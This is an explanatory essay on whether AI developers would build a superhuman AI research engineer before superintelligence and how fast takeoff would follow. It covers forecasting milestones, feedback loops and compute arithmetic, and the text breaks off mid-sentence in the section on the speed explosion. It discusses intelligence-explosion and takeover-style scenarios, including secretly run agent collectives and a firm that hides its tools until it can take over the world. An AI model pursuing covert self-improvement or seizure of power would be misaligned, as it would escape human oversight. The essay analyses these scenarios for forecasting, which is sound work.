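# Would developers build a superhuman AI engineer before a superintelligence, and how fast would takeoff then be?

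## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work even better, so that years of progress happen in months. Alan Turing speculated along these lines in the early 1950s, and the mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind (quoted in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*).

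Good starts with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, but his argument only requires it to outdo them at designing machines. A system that was superb at building AI and mediocre at law, biology and salesmanship could set off the same loop. Developers could therefore reach superintelligence by first building a superhuman AI engineer.

### The scenario and its rivals

Suppose a company trains a super-engineer, meaning a system that is better than the company's best staff at the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, though not necessarily at other work. The company keeps the system for internal use and runs many thousands of copies in its own datacentres, on its own research problems. The copies write training code, launch experiments, read the results and propose what to try next. Each improved model replaces the one before, while customers keep using an older,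 weaker product. Some time later the company completes a superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It has to decide whether to release the ASI only after completing it.

The best-known account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and a superintelligence in December. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates behind those dates, with very wide error margins.

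Parts of this are already ordinary practice. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that developers often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. According to Inc. Russia, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them. As far as outsiders can tell, no one has built the super-engineer yet. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

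Alternatively, in a scenario closer to Good's, one general system could improve at everything together and surpass people in AI research, medicine, strategy and persuasion at about the same time. No company would then have a superhuman AI engineer without also having a superintelligence.

Automation could instead spread gradually across the whole economy. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sorts the people who have thought most about this into two camps. One expects a faster takeoff, with steady progress and then an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by better algorithms. The other expects chips and robots to drive a slower acceleration over 5 to 20 years, with algorithms playing a minimal part. The faster camp draws mostly on mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and the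 slower one on economics, so some of the disagreement may come from the models people learned to think with.

It may also be impossible to identify a superhuman AI engineer when it arrives. The essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process in which many specialised tools each automate some routine part of research, with no single entity rewriting itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also predicts no recognisably discrete event. On that view, one can still ask whether AI research will be automated before other work, though it may not happen on a particular day.

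### Order and speed

The scenario combines the claim that developers would build a superhuman AI engineer before a superintelligence with the claim that superintelligence would follow quickly once the engineer exists. Takeoff is the period between a stated early milestone and superintelligence, and its speed refers to how much calendar time that period takes.

Even if developers build a superhuman AI engineer before a superintelligence, the speed of takeoff remains uncertain. Progress initially speeds up when AI takes over the research, but Davidson and colleagues point out that it may then slow down again if the feedback is too weak. *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. Its simulations with an automated researcher range from a takeoff of months to an explosion that fizzles out and has to wait for more computing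 power.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, lists four frictions that could slow things down after that. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the others. And some steps take a long time whoever is in charge. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed, suggests that automation could overcome these frictions. Whether it does depends heavily on the returns to software research, which economists write as r. This is the number of times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

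AI Futures Project made explicit in its August 2026 update that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A short takeoff in such a forecast describes what the technology would allow, and a company or government could still decide to go slower.

Knowing how fast takeoff would be also doesn't tell us which system would come first. A very fast takeoff could produce a general system that surpassed people in every field at once, with no superhuman engineer before it. If developers did build a superhuman engineer first, it could run short of computing power, and progress would then depend on the slow build-out of chips and robots that the economists expect.

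### The rungs of the ladder

"Better than people at AI research" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters divide progress into milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a short definition of one, the Automated Coder (AC), which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The higher milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence. The table explains each milestone in plain terms and gives the test that the AI Futures Model applies.

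| Milestone | Plain meaning | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| AC | The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone codes as productively as today's human coders would without AI |
| SAR | Roughly, the company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | The AI passes the AC test and, using 1% of the computing power, matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
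| TED-AI | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of US remote-work jobs, though not all at the same time |
| ASI | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those jobs the AI beats the best human by twice the margin by which the best human beats the median professional |

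Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing, and it is most of what separates an AC from a SAR. An AC carries out other people's ideas very well. A SAR has the ideas too, and at that point human researchers have nothing left to add. The super-engineer of the scenario therefore belongs at about the SAR rung. (The model also has a rung for a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is as far beyond the top human researcher, twice over, as that person is beyond the median one.)

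These definitions settle part of the question of order. A superintelligence is better than people at virtually everything, including coding and AI research, so an AC or a SAR can't come after it. The open question is whether there is a gap, and whether it is long enough for a company to use the engineer. The claim that the SAR comes well before TED-AI could easily be false, which makes it a much stronger prediction than the claim that the AC comes before superintelligence.

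The gaps between the lower milestones could also vanish. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder being a full superhuman researcher, partly because people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. For the higher milestones, AI Futures Project concedes that its model translates ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Estimating how long a super-engineer would stay a specialist depends on that translation, so the model's dates for TED-AI and ASI deserve less trust than its dates for the AC.

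### Speed, copies and quality

Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that could "outnumber, outpace, and outperform" people. A system can have one of these advantages without the others.

Speed is the easiest to picture. 80,000 Hours asks the reader to imagine a very capable person who thinks sixty times faster than we do, so one of our minutes is like an hour to them. Forecasters express this as subjective time, the time a person would need for the same amount of thinking.

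The number of copies depends on computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from OpenAI's capacity to generate tokens (words or pieces of words), which is on the order of 10¹³ a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens over runs of up to eight hours, which can be treated as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system at the level of a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, and it could well cost more. Even the low end is far above the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

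The superhuman coder of *Takeoff Forecast* needs only the skill of the company's best human coder. It is superhuman because the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than that coder. It could do all this without having a thought that would surprise a good engineer. Agent-5, a later system in *AI 2027*, also surpasses humans in quality of thought. In the passage that *When Decades Become Days* quotes, 400,000 copies work together, and each is twice as far beyond the best human genius in AI research as that genius is beyond a typical scientist at a leading lab.

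An AI's advantages in numbers, speed and judgement are poor substitutes for one another. Extra copies duplicate each other's work or wait for results they depend on, and Chan and colleagues doubt that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. Faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner, but a researcher with better judgement picks the right experiments and so needs fewer of them. This is why the AI Futures Project expects that improving research taste, more than improving code, would drive an intelligence explosion if there is one.

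### Where progress comes from, and the three loops

AI improves because developers put more into it. They use more computing power ("compute") to train models, run them, and do the experiments that show which ideas work. They find or generate better data, and they invent better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. They also hire researchers, whose labour produces the algorithms and much of the data. A super-engineer multiplies research labour but doesn't in itself add chips.

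Davidson and colleagues, at the research institute Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could contribute to its own improvement. In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, and the improved AI does more or better software research on the same stock of chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips lead to better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories, producing more chips.

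The loops differ greatly in how long one cycle takes. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of chips is slow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. Building a new factory takes years.

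So the software loop would turn fastest. Davidson and colleagues also expect it to be the first that AI can run without people. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. They can also observe their own workflows directly, but not a chip manufacturer's. Much chip expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and testing a chip idea means making something physical. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. AI can still help people with hardware in the meantime, as it already does with chip design.

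The first loop to close may not be strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that the software loop alone would be enough, rising to about 75% with the chip technology loop added and about 90% with all three loops. These estimates exclude the effects of regulation and conflict. 80,000 Hours also considers the evidence stronger for the chip hardware loop than for the algorithmic one. The secret super-engineer scenario relies on the software loop, which is the fastest of the three but also the most likely to be too weak.

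### More work done is not the same as faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten working days, with four spent writing code, four waiting for experiments to run, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If an AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the four days of coding shrink to about twenty minutes and the project takes about six days. The labour uplift, meaning how many times more work people get done with AI help, is 100 for coding, but the project as a whole is only about 1.7 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would leave the project's speedup at about 1.7 if the other six days stayed the same.

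Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to a whole company. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, and they guess that overall algorithmic progress would then be about 5 times faster. A real company can adapt more than the ten-day project can, because once labour is abundant it can switch to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments.

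Their 5 is a progress multiplier, meaning that algorithms improve 5 times faster with AI help than with human researchers alone. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, which the coder doesn't speed up. If algorithms and chips each accounted for half of progress, algorithms improving 5 times faster would make overall progress 3 times faster. The same AI system can therefore be accurately described by 100, 5 or 3, depending on what is being measured. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in an internal survey in April 2026, AI Futures Project read it as evidence about coding. A fourfold gain in coding could have a much smaller effect on how soon the next model arrives.

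## Arguments about whether an AI engineer would come before a superintelligence

People disagree about whether developers would build a superhuman AI engineer noticeably before a superintelligence, at a point when the engineer was still unremarkable at other work.

The idea that developers would build an AI engineer before a superintelligence goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who began writing about "seed AI" around 2000. A seed AI is a program that can understand and rewrite its own design. It could start well below human level at most things if it was good enough at programming to make itself slightly better. Each improvement would then make it better at improving itself further.

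Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later turned this into a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by putting the ability it already has into improving AI. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. That was enough to double the reaction every two minutes, and a figure slightly below 1 would have let it die out. In his scenario for very high returns, the AI first rewrites its software or gets hold of more hardware, and only afterwards becomes clever enough to crack problems such as protein structure prediction. So the engineer comes before the biologist. (In reality DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can't program at all, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020.)

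The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the rate at which an AI system gets more intelligent as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's crossover is the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Suppose an AI does 5% of the research on a project and a new version is 20% better at that research. The project's total research effort then rises by 1%. If the AI were doing 80% of the research, the same improvement would add 16%, and the next version would come correspondingly sooner.

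A specialist in AI research could reach crossover, but Bostrom's fraction doesn't imply that it is more likely than a generalist to get there first. Bostrom also pointed to resources that a new human-level AI might quickly exploit, such as the text of the internet or a lot more hardware. Developers have already trained their models on much of that text and already fill enormous datacentres, so a new system is unlikely to find either unused. Anyone arguing that the engineer would come first therefore has to explain why skill at AI research would arrive early.

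### Four premises

The usual explanation combines four claims that people often run together:

- Checking: computers can check code and training results automatically, so developers can train AI to produce them.
- Custom: an AI company is its own best customer for an AI engineer.
- Narrowness: AI research takes fewer abilities than human work as a whole.
- Payback: progress in AI research helps the company build its next model.

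If all four premises hold, developers have the means and the motive to develop AI's skill at AI research ahead of its other skills. But each premise could be true of coding and false of research, and the full scenario requires an AI that can do more than code.

### Checking the work

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. This works best when scoring is fast and hard to cheat. Code is close to ideal because a computer can test it in seconds. A business strategy has no such test, and its results may take years to appear.

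AI research falls somewhere between the two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts it near the coding end, which is a large part of why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He answered readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, Cindy Wu, had argued that most of the work in building general AI is defining a good metric. A developer has to turn a vague aim into a number, and a system trained hard on that number may learn to raise it without getting closer to the aim.

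Patel replied that AI research already has measures that are hard to game. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, researchers measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggested other measures that don't depend on any particular way of building AI, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

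This answer works well for pre-training, but less well for everything a company does afterwards to make a model useful, where Wu's point about vague aims applies. Even when a computer can check a result, doing so may take a lot of time and computing power. Testing a function takes almost none of either, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's chips. Researchers get round this by trying ideas on small models and extrapolating, but they still have to judge which small successes will hold up at scale, and they get feedback on those judgements slowly.

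A better scientific approach sometimes scores worse than its rivals at first. The page introducing the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* interview (2026) notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, so astronomers who judged theories on accuracy alone would have rejected the better one. Similarly, other methods beat neural networks on standard tests for long stretches before the 2010s. An automated researcher that kept only ideas that scored well right away would be excellent at refining the current approach but might never find the one that should replace it.

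### Mathematics as a preview

Patel bases much of his case on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026, according to Patel, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The first problems AI solved were ones where someone had already stated precisely what would count as an answer. AI has made much less progress in building new theories.

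Patel thinks this pattern would matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory is worth more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it will use one that nobody can explain. He argues that trying thousands of possible tweaks would be enormously valuable in machine learning, though it would be a poor way to do mathematics. His example is again the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough to find it.

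The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that proving things and asking good questions are different skills. There are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. A machine that could rate how interesting each statement was wouldn't help either, because there isn't time to look at them all. Mathematicians somehow find the good questions without generating most of the bad ones.

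Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI is good at asking questions, because no good benchmark exists for it. That also means developers have no good training data for the skill and no reward that a program can calculate. He can't see why models would have the skill unless they picked it up while learning to do other things.

Patel quotes this to argue the opposite. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, he says, so lacking that ability can't be much of an obstacle. That is a fair point about how much an AI can achieve without it, but mathematicians had spent a century or more writing down precise questions for AI to answer. AI research has one such standing question, how to get a better model from the same chips, and far fewer ready-made questions beneath it. Checking a formal proof also takes very little computing power,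 whereas testing a bad idea in machine learning uses chips that could have tested a better one. AI research therefore faces a version of Ord's problem, with too many possible experiments instead of too many possible questions.

Some mathematicians expect that the distinction between proving theorems and posing questions won't matter for long. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he expected much the same for what professional mathematicians now do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Both know the work well, but their forecasts would be stronger evidence if an AI had already opened up a new field.

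### The company as its own customer

An AI company that wants to automate hospital work has to learn how hospitals operate, persuade them to share records and satisfy their regulators. It needs nobody's permission to automate its own research. Its engineers can also use a tool that makes frequent mistakes, because they quickly spot bad suggestions and know why they are bad. They can then explain the problem in person to the people who train the model.

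This is a real advantage, but it explains why a company would focus on AI research and is little evidence of how hard that research is to automate. Outside programmers will also pay for a good coding assistant, so a company with no interest in automating its research would still build one. Those programmers have much less use for a system that decides which training methods are worth investigating.

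The company also has a reason to prioritize AI research over a skill such as law, because a model that gets better at AI research both earns more money and shortens the work on its successor. A model that gets better at law earns more money too, and the company can spend it on chips, which also improve the successor. Which investment is worth more depends on whether researchers or chips are in shorter supply, and on how much progress additional software research yields.

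### How narrow is AI research?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers need to automate "just AI research". They don't need to automate robotics or laboratory work in biology, which people who doubt that AI will transform the world often point to as obstacles. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of something to try, writes the code, interprets the result and starts again, all on a computer.

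Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were surprisingly simple. One was to normalise the numbers inside a network. Another, the residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. He describes a third as fixing a bug, and it changed researchers' view of how much data a model of a given size needs. These examples show that a good idea can be easy to carry out, but not that it was easy to pick out from the thousands of equally simple ideas that did nothing, which is the part of the job in dispute.

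Better support comes from a study that Patel describes having done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public pre-training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years and found that the data accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training. The main advances in the data were better ways of filtering it and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers work out without being experts in other fields. If that holds for private datasets too, an AI wouldn't need to know much medicine to improve the data from which a model learns medicine. The study covers only pre-training, and later stages may rely more on doctors and lawyers.

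Aschenbrenner expected AI equivalent to junior software engineers some time before true automated researchers. He acknowledged that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and his best guess was that this would cause a delay of a couple of years.

An AI engineer would be useful for building a superintelligence because advances in AI tend to improve many skills at once. But the more general those advances are, the faster the engineer's successors get good at everything else, and the shorter the specialist stage is. Patel expects roughly a year between an AI that is very good at machine-learning research and systems that are as generally capable as people. For the engineer to be a distinct stage, developers have to train it hard enough on research that this skill improves faster than its other skills, and the methods it discovers still have to carry over to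 other work.

### Does choosing what to research take general intelligence?

Deciding what to work on seems to draw on everything a person knows. A good research director has some sense of which ideas from other fields might apply, what the company can afford, why a respectable line of work has stalled, and when to give up. If an AI needs very general ability to do this better than the best people, a full super-engineer may be most of the way to a superintelligence, and the time between them could be too short to be useful. One participant in the published debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* goes further and treats the ability to originate ideas as what people are asking about when they ask whether AI has become general.

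Aschenbrenner's chapter contains the best reply, though he offers it in response to a different worry, about limited computing power. An intern at a leading AI company told him about repeatedly proposing experiments to a supervisor who said the results were already predictable. The supervisor had learned to predict them from years of running experiments. An AI could learn from far more, since a company could train it to predict the outcomes of millions of past experiments and check its predictions against the results. Research taste would then be an intuition that comes from practice, like a chess player's feel for a position, and chess programs became superhuman without becoming good at anything else.

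That covers much of research taste, perhaps most of what a researcher uses in an ordinary week. But the supervisor judged experiments that someone had already proposed. A record of past experiments contains few examples of starting a new line of research, and a company may not know for years whether starting one was wise.

A super-engineer could also come before a superintelligence if it were general but not good at everything. The best human researchers are general intelligences, but they would make poor surgeons and diplomats because they have never practised. An AI could also lack practice in other fields, though it would catch up quickly if it could learn quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, speaking in November 2026 to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI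 had fully automated the research. On that view, the engineer comes first, but a superintelligence follows soon after.

### Hanson and the rest of the economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these questions on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It keeps the best ones to itself, uses them to build better tools, and plans to reveal itself only when it can more or less take over the world. This is nearly the secret super-engineer scenario, but without the AI. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make it better at building tools. Engelbart's group invented the computer mouse and much else, but it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry,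 which adopted and developed its ideas.

This rested on Hanson's view that progress mostly consists of many small contributions, spread over a great many people and firms who trade with and copy each other. On Yudkowsky's summary, which he says Hanson hadn't confirmed, no single AI would for some time contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. AI would do a little of the world's mental work at first and then steadily more. Research would be one of many fields in which this happened, and no company would pass through a stage of having a superhuman engineer in an otherwise familiar world. Hanson still expected growth to become fast, and predicted that the world economy would eventually double in between a month and a year.

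Yudkowsky replies that none of the earlier cases changed the human brain. People couldn't use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Improvements to Engelbart's tools left the engineers using them unchanged, whereas an AI engineer would be improving the engineer itself.

Developments since then partly support both of them. A handful of companies build the leading models, so development is more concentrated than Hanson's picture suggests. But those models learned from text that much of humanity wrote and run on chips from a worldwide supply chain, and no single brilliant rewrite produced them. Aschenbrenner reports a related puzzle from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies if more research effort speeds up AI so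 much. The academics may lack chips, or they may not know what the companies know. Either way, they haven't contributed much despite their numbers, which is a problem for Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributors. A shortage of chips would also limit a million automated researchers.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accepted that AI would automate AI research but denied that this had to produce a single superintelligent agent. Developing an AI system involves separate tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, training and testing. Automated services could do each of them, and better services would help developers make better services. Progress could speed up enormously without any system rewriting itself or pursuing aims beyond its assigned task. Eventually there would be services for practically everything, including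 developing new services.

On this view, the superhuman AI engineer still comes before a superintelligence, but as a collection of services. Society could then have superhuman ability at virtually every task without anyone building a single agent that has all those abilities.

One objection to Drexler is that developers have found it easier to train one general model and use it for everything than to assemble many specialised ones. Customers also like to hand over a long job and have the system plan the steps, since coordinating many services by hand is a lot of work. Drexler's defenders can answer that copies of one general model, each doing a bounded task, still amount to a set of services. That seems right, and it leaves intact his main point that automated research doesn't require a superintelligent agent. However, automated research would make such an agent much easier for any company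 to build.

### Broad automation and physical capital

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who is a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that research and development would contribute less than people assume. Economies also grow because firms build more machines, factories and power stations, which better ideas alone don't supply. Automating research completely also takes a wide range of skills, and by the time AI has them all, it should already be doing a great deal of other work.

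Erdil's argument counts against a narrow AI engineer. If he is right, AI would spread through offices and factories first, and the last parts of AI research would be automated at about the same time as the last parts of many other jobs. In his conversation with Kokotajlo for Patel, Erdil put the chance of a self-sustaining software feedback loop within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

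The reply is that economic value is the wrong measure of what comes first. Research could be a small part of the economy and still be what an AI company most wants to automate, for the reasons of custom and payback. A developer can use AI on its own code without waiting for anyone to build a factory. But the reply doesn't address the supply of chips, so Erdil could be wrong about the order and still be right about the speed of takeoff.

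### A coder and a researcher with taste

Most of the arguments that an AI engineer would come before a superintelligence are much stronger for the Automated Coder than for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Automatic tests show whether code works, but not whether it was worth writing. Outside demand gives companies a reason to build good AI coders, but little reason to build AI research directors. The comparison with mathematics also mostly supports the Automated Coder coming first, since AI has excelled at problems that people had already stated.

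The blog Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes the blog in his own name, makes the same distinction in different terms. Weak recursion is when a technology helps to make better versions of itself, as railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion is when it plans and builds its own successor. When a company reports that AI has sped up its progress on well-specified tasks, the author asks who specifies them, and he suspects that it is usually people. An Automated Coder could speed up weak recursion a great deal while people still decide what to build.

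The arguments from narrowness and payback also apply to a researcher with taste, if developers can train taste roughly as Aschenbrenner imagines. There is now some evidence on this, and it differs between the two skills Ord distinguishes, answering questions and asking them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. The model decides what to try, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the score reflects how much computing power the model needs to match a human expert's result. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So at least one important part of taste doesn't seem to require a superintelligence.

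Models seem to be weaker at choosing research problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models in political economy against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions. This result may not carry over to machine learning, and an AI company can make do with a less profound question if the answer lowers its costs. But models also fell short in a test on AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new training technique that could match one from a human paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

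These results fit a future in which the superhuman coder arrives years before superintelligence and people keep choosing the questions for some time. If the missing skill then turned out to need a general advance, that advance could produce the Superhuman AI Researcher and systems better than experts at most other work at nearly the same time, so a company would have a super-engineer for almost no time before it had the broader systems too.

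## How faster thinking shortens calendar time, and what it leaves unchanged

An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person, without breaks, does a year's thinking in 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days. That compares it with a person who never sleeps. A normal working year is about 2,000 hours, which the AI matches in 40 hours.

AI 2027 gives its fictional systems similar speeds. In March 2027 the company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. By June, the few human researchers who still contribute wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. In September the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. By mid-2028, six months have amounted to a century within the collective of Agent-5 copies, which works out at 200 times human speed.

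Even in the scenario, progress doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of thinking. Fifty thousand coders at 30 times normal speed do the work of 1.5 million, yet algorithms improve only 4 times faster. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Even then, algorithms improve only about 50 times faster, because experiments have to wait for computing power. This figure matches Agent-4's thinking speed only by coincidence.

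### Speed and copies

Fifty researchers at ordinary speed and one researcher at fifty times that speed do the same amount of thinking in a year. They would take equally long to read 5,000 papers, since the fifty can split the papers among themselves. But the fifty can't split up a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, so it takes them about as long as it would take one of them, and the fast researcher finishes it fifty times sooner. For a given amount of thinking, then, speed is usually worth at least as much as having more researchers.

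Running a model faster takes far more chip time per token, though. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models two stages of the work. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Many copies can share one reading, so a chip produces much more text in total when it runs hundreds of copies slowly than when it runs a few quickly.

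AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* considers a hypothetical 2027 chip and a model whose parameters fill 5 terabytes. If 440 copies share one chip, the chip has to read 16 terabytes for each step, 5 for the parameters and 11 for the copies' working memory. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A company could instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them, which gives each copy 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at the slow speed or 1,000 at the fast one. Making each copy 30 times faster cuts the total amount of thinking by more than nine-tenths. Spreading the model over still more chips brings smaller and smaller gains in speed, because the chips have to wait for signals from each other.

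*AI 2027* includes a chart that converts token rates into multiples of human thinking speed, assuming that people think at 10 words a second. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so the slow copies think at about 3 times human speed and the fast ones at about 100 times. If people think at 5 words a second, both multiples double. For the third quarter of 2027, the forecast gives 500,000 copies running at 360 tokens a second, or about 27 times human speed. That is more copies than in the scenario itself, at about half the speed.

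Existing hardware has the same trade-off. According to the forecast, an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reads about 3.6 terabytes a second from memory, and its successor, the B200, reads 8. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer that reads 21,000 terabytes a second but holds only 44 gigabytes. Storing the 5-terabyte model would take more than a hundred of these chips, at $2–3 million each. Developers are also getting more out of their chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Companies can use extra capacity to run more copies or faster ones.

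A high token rate is useful only if the tokens contain useful thought. The forecast assumes that the reasoning models of 2024 produced about 100 tokens a second, and eight tokens of working for each token of answer. If an AI needs eight pages of working where an expert needs one, it has to think eight times faster to keep up. But Agent-3 passes its thoughts along as long lists of numbers, which *AI 2027* calls "neuralese", and each list could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. Its effective speed could then rise without more steps per second.

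Agents also spend time waiting for programs to run. Chan and colleagues counted 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day, which is only about 17 a second over eight hours, barely above human speed by the scenario's measure. This is one reason to measure how fast an AI finishes tasks instead of how fast it produces text. The superhuman coder's factor of 30 is a task speed, as *When Decades Become Days* notes, so a coder could reach it partly by making fewer mistakes.

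### The speed explosion

An early argument for an intelligence explosion relied on speed alone. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a version in 1985. Yudkowsky gave a short, widely quoted version in the 1990s, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed it as the "speed explosion".

Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then AIs that think at human speed take over the engineering. They need 18 months for the next doubling. Now they run on computers that are twice as fast, so they get through the next 18 months of work in 9 calendar months, and the 18 months after that in 4.5. The total time is

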